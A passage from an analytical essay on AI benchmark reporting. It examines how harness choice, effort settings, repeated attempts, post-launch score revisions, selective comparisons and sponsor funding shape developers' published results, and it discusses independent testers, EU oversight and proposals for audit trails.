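| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. With the adapter and reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

The choice of harness can also change which model appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness. That is about nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same harness, but 21 points below the 100% Astra scored on a different one. A harness built for Claude might close the 21-point gap. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that its software raised the weaker Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

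According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. A company that plans to use OpenAI's own coding tool, which retains reasoning and compacts long histories, should probably care more about the adapter score. A company choosing between developers needs scores for every model, either all from the standard harness or each from that model's best harness.

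Reporting a score without its harness causes confusion. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement gives 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and names no harness. News outlets then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage did this. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Two months later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the newest model's 100% without mentioning the harness.

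### How many attempts, and which one to report

Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test. If it gets three attempts at each problem and one success is enough, its expected score is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A developer also raises the score, though by less, when it runs the whole test several times and publishes the best result.

OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." On ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across six effort settings, averaging 98.3%, so reporting the maximum added 1.6 points to the average. As with the variants on Arena, part of that gain may be luck, which would raise the top score among six equally good settings by an average of 1.27 standard errors.

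Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of that launch post. A draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure was close to the 99.9% that ARC Prize recorded at the "high" setting. Other scores changed after publication, including these on the hardest tier of FrontierMath:

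| Model | First version, September 3 | Later that afternoon | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

These percentages all fit a test of 41 problems. If the test had 41, Fable 5.1 went from 36 solved to 32 and then 34, while Astra stayed at 40. A score near 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of almost 6 points, so two runs could easily differ this much by chance. Astra led in every version, but on that count its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from four problems to eight for a few hours.

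Astra's reported rate of making things up on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, then returned to 12.2%. Because both rates moved together, a change in the measurement seems more likely than an attempt to flatter the new model. Some edits also helped competitors, with Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each gaining between one and two points on a healthcare test.

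OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. But at least one of the new figures came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It raised Sol's score on the internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it was considering changing the score back. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, since the model version and settings often shift in the last days before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They noted that developers can quickly rerun a test under new conditions for marketing, and that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test.

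The version of the model can also matter. Some early users of GPT-6.2 Astra rated it more highly than the public did after its release. According to TecStudio, an OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference to changes the company made in the few days before launch, after those users had tried it.

### Which rivals to compare, and what to leave out

In the longer GPT-5.5 tables, 13 of the 37 rows have no score from another company. Some of these gaps are reasonable. For example, OpenAI left rivals' results out of a test of customer service for a telecoms firm because the rivals had used adjusted prompts and its own models had not. It told readers that the comparison would have been unfair to GPT-5.5. It gives no such explanation for most of the other gaps.

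A developer also chooses which of a rival's settings to show. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charted score against price. Mowshowitz calls the first chart "the most comical and extreme" because it shows the cost of Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 at that setting and costs about $26.50 per task, compared with 62 and $4 for Astra. Fable 5.2 also scores 62 at one effort level lower, so anyone satisfied with that score would compare Astra's price with Fable 5.2's price at the lower level.

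A developer's decision to leave out a test is the hardest for outsiders to judge. OpenAI created GDPval, a test of office tasks, and used it to promote GPT-5.5, but reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The model may have done badly, or OpenAI may have been replacing the test, since by November its charts used what appears to be a second, internal version of GDPval.

Developers sometimes keep a doubtful score and add a warning. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI attached a note to SWE-Bench Pro that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote for Opus 4.7, Anthropic says its memorisation screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version. Ganhotra objects that both companies knew enough to add the footnotes but kept reporting the scores. Anthropic was ahead on the test that OpenAI's warning covered.

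Readers can't work out from either note how far to discount the score. Suppose a developer's screen flags 50 of 500 problems, and the model solves all 50 of those and 80% of the rest. The published score is 82%, and the score without the flagged problems is 80%, so memorisation hardly matters. If the screen flags 250 problems and the solve rates stay the same, the published score is 90%, ten points higher than the score without them. Developers could report both scores by adding one row to the table.

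### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the questions and solutions.

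Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but that agreement was only verbal. Epoch AI began setting aside a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

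In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 to the public and Epoch AI ran the test itself. The model scored around 10%, about 15 points below OpenAI's own result. OpenAI's run used 180 problems and Epoch AI's used 290, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

Differences in how the tests were run could explain why Epoch AI measured a lower score for o3 than the highest one OpenAI had reported. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as suggesting that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, given the model more computing time, or tested it on a different subset of problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure that agreed with Epoch AI's. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products.

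If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model would probably have scored above 10% on a set that included many of the same problems. The result is therefore some evidence that OpenAI did not train on them, though not proof, because the version had changed. Customers still had reason to complain that OpenAI announced a score from a model and setup they could not buy four months later.

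### Do self-reported scores run high?

Several of the models in earlier sections have both a developer's score and an outsider's. Putting them side by side with o3 gives a rough idea of the size of the differences:

| Test and model | Developer | Outside tester | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, o3 | 25% | 10% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 53% | +4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% | +0.5 |
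| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | −2.5 |

In the two Terminal-Bench pairs, the scores are close, and the developer's score is higher in one and lower in the other. The two larger gaps both favour the developer, and in both pairs the test conditions are known to differ. On the exam, the difference was the safeguards that made Fable 5 refuse some questions. These four pairs are just the ones available, not a fair sample, so they can't show what is typical.

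Repeated runs under the same conditions don't tend to produce lower scores than developers report, which suggests that developers aren't inventing results or rounding them up. But a developer can still bias its results by always choosing settings that suit it. A researcher could test for this by comparing how a developer treats its own models and its rivals'. Suppose a company's published scores average 5 points above an independent tester's for its own models, and 1 point above for everyone else's. A generous test harness would explain the 1 point that all the models share. The other 4 would come from favouritism, or from the company knowing its own models better than others. A convincing answer would require dozens of such comparisons, using the same model versions and the same tasks.

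### What sponsored drug trials suggest

Medicine has had this problem for longer and has better data on it. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that rate, if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reported favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

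On standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, the sponsored studies were about as sound as the others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received what. The usual measures of quality therefore did not explain the difference. It could come from decisions that those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or publishing only the trials that went well. AI developers also have the most freedom in choosing which rivals to compare against and which results to publish.

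The ratio of 1.27 describes how often a study comes out in the company's favour. It doesn't measure bias in AI benchmarks, and it doesn't mean that their scores are 27% too high. The ratio may not be entirely due to bias either, because companies may sponsor trials of treatments that are more likely to work.

AI scores are easier to correct than drug trial results. A trial can take years and cost millions of dollars, while an outsider can often repeat a benchmark within days of a model's launch, as Epoch AI did with o3. But AI scores are harder to trust because developers face fewer disclosure rules. Drug companies usually have to register a trial in advance and say what they will measure, and regulators can demand the underlying data before the drug goes on sale. An AI developer can run 30 benchmarks, publish 14, and leave no public record of the rest.

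### The case for testing in-house

Developers know their models best, and OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 strongly supports letting them do the testing. An outside harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move is a poor measure of what the model can do for a customer whose software keeps that reasoning. Bigio and Sanders, the OpenAI employees who ran the study, write that they had seen the same mistake on other public benchmarks. An independent score can therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to the model.

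Developers also need accurate figures for themselves. If a company underestimates how well a model can attack computer systems, it may release the model without enough safeguards. This risk gives the company a reason to test carefully, but doesn't oblige it to publish everything it finds. For dangerous abilities, the company may even have a commercial reason to prefer a low score, because a high one can delay a release or force it to spend more on security.

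Developers do publish results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's two audits discredited coding tests that it had recommended. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the second audit came out alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, when a company would rather talk about its scores. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra show the model in last place on Humanity's Last Exam. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's charts for Fable 5.2 include a few tests on which its cheaper Opus 5.5 does better.

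These examples make outright dishonesty seem unlikely, at least as a general practice. They are weaker evidence about whether developers choose which results to publish. OpenAI's audits made every developer's scores on those tests less meaningful, including Anthropic's, which had been ahead of GPT-5.5's on SWE-Bench Pro in April. The findings may be correct, and much of the evidence for them is public, but they don't show what OpenAI does with an awkward result that affects only OpenAI.

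### Who tests independently, and on what terms

Independent evaluators need funding, and much of the money in AI belongs to developers. Arena sells analyses to developers, and Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding. METR, a non-profit that relies on donations, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests some models before release under voluntary agreements.

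Running the tests is expensive. ARC Prize's listed costs for its 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, at six effort settings with each of two harnesses, total about $358,500. Few universities could afford that for every important model. A tester that depends on free credits from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if nobody asks for a favour.

Anyone can pay to use a released model, but outside testers need the developer's consent to examine one before release or to see records of how it behaves inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, went further than most outside assessments. METR received internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded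 that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, a finding that a company's staff would have found awkward to publish about their employer.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, since METR does not sell the model and has seen the redacted evidence, but it is much weaker than a result that others could check.

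The European Commission no longer depends on developers' voluntary cooperation to evaluate their models. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as TNW reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The Commission has this power to enforce the law and investigate serious risks. It could check whether a developer was honest in its safety testing. That work doesn't require it to find out which model writes better contracts or to publish a ranking for buyers, so a firm choosing software will still depend on developers and private testers.

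### No score without an audit trail

Outsiders could check much more if developers published more about each result. Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what the hidden tests require that the instructions don't mention, what the tester did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also have to report the score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The same rules would cover a company's internal tests.

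OpenAI could make Expert-SWE easier to verify without releasing any tasks. It could state how many tasks there are, who wrote and checked them, and how the grader works. It could also let an outside reviewer inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing the full set would be a mistake because later models would then train on the tasks.

Developers have no such excuse for withholding details about public tests. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI announced its audit of SWE-Bench Pro without releasing its verdict on each task. With a list of the 200 tasks that the audit's agents and researcher classed as broken, anyone who had kept models' results for each task could rescore them on the other 531 and see whether their ranking changed. Without the list, every developer has to repeat the audit or keep using scores that OpenAI has shown to be unreliable.

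Ganhotra's list mostly concerns the test. The ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra cases suggest adding the details of the run, including the exact model version, harness, effort setting and number of attempts. Chen would also like developers to explain what changed whenever they revise a published number. A developer could still leave out tests that went badly unless it announced the list of tests before running them, as drug companies do with trials.

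An independent tester with a fixed list could do most of this by running the same tests on every model, at settings customers can buy, and publishing the bad results with the good ones. But the pylint task described earlier would be just as unfair, because its hidden tests would still reject correct repairs. ARC Prize already runs its own test on private questions and labels the two harnesses separately. It also warns that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.
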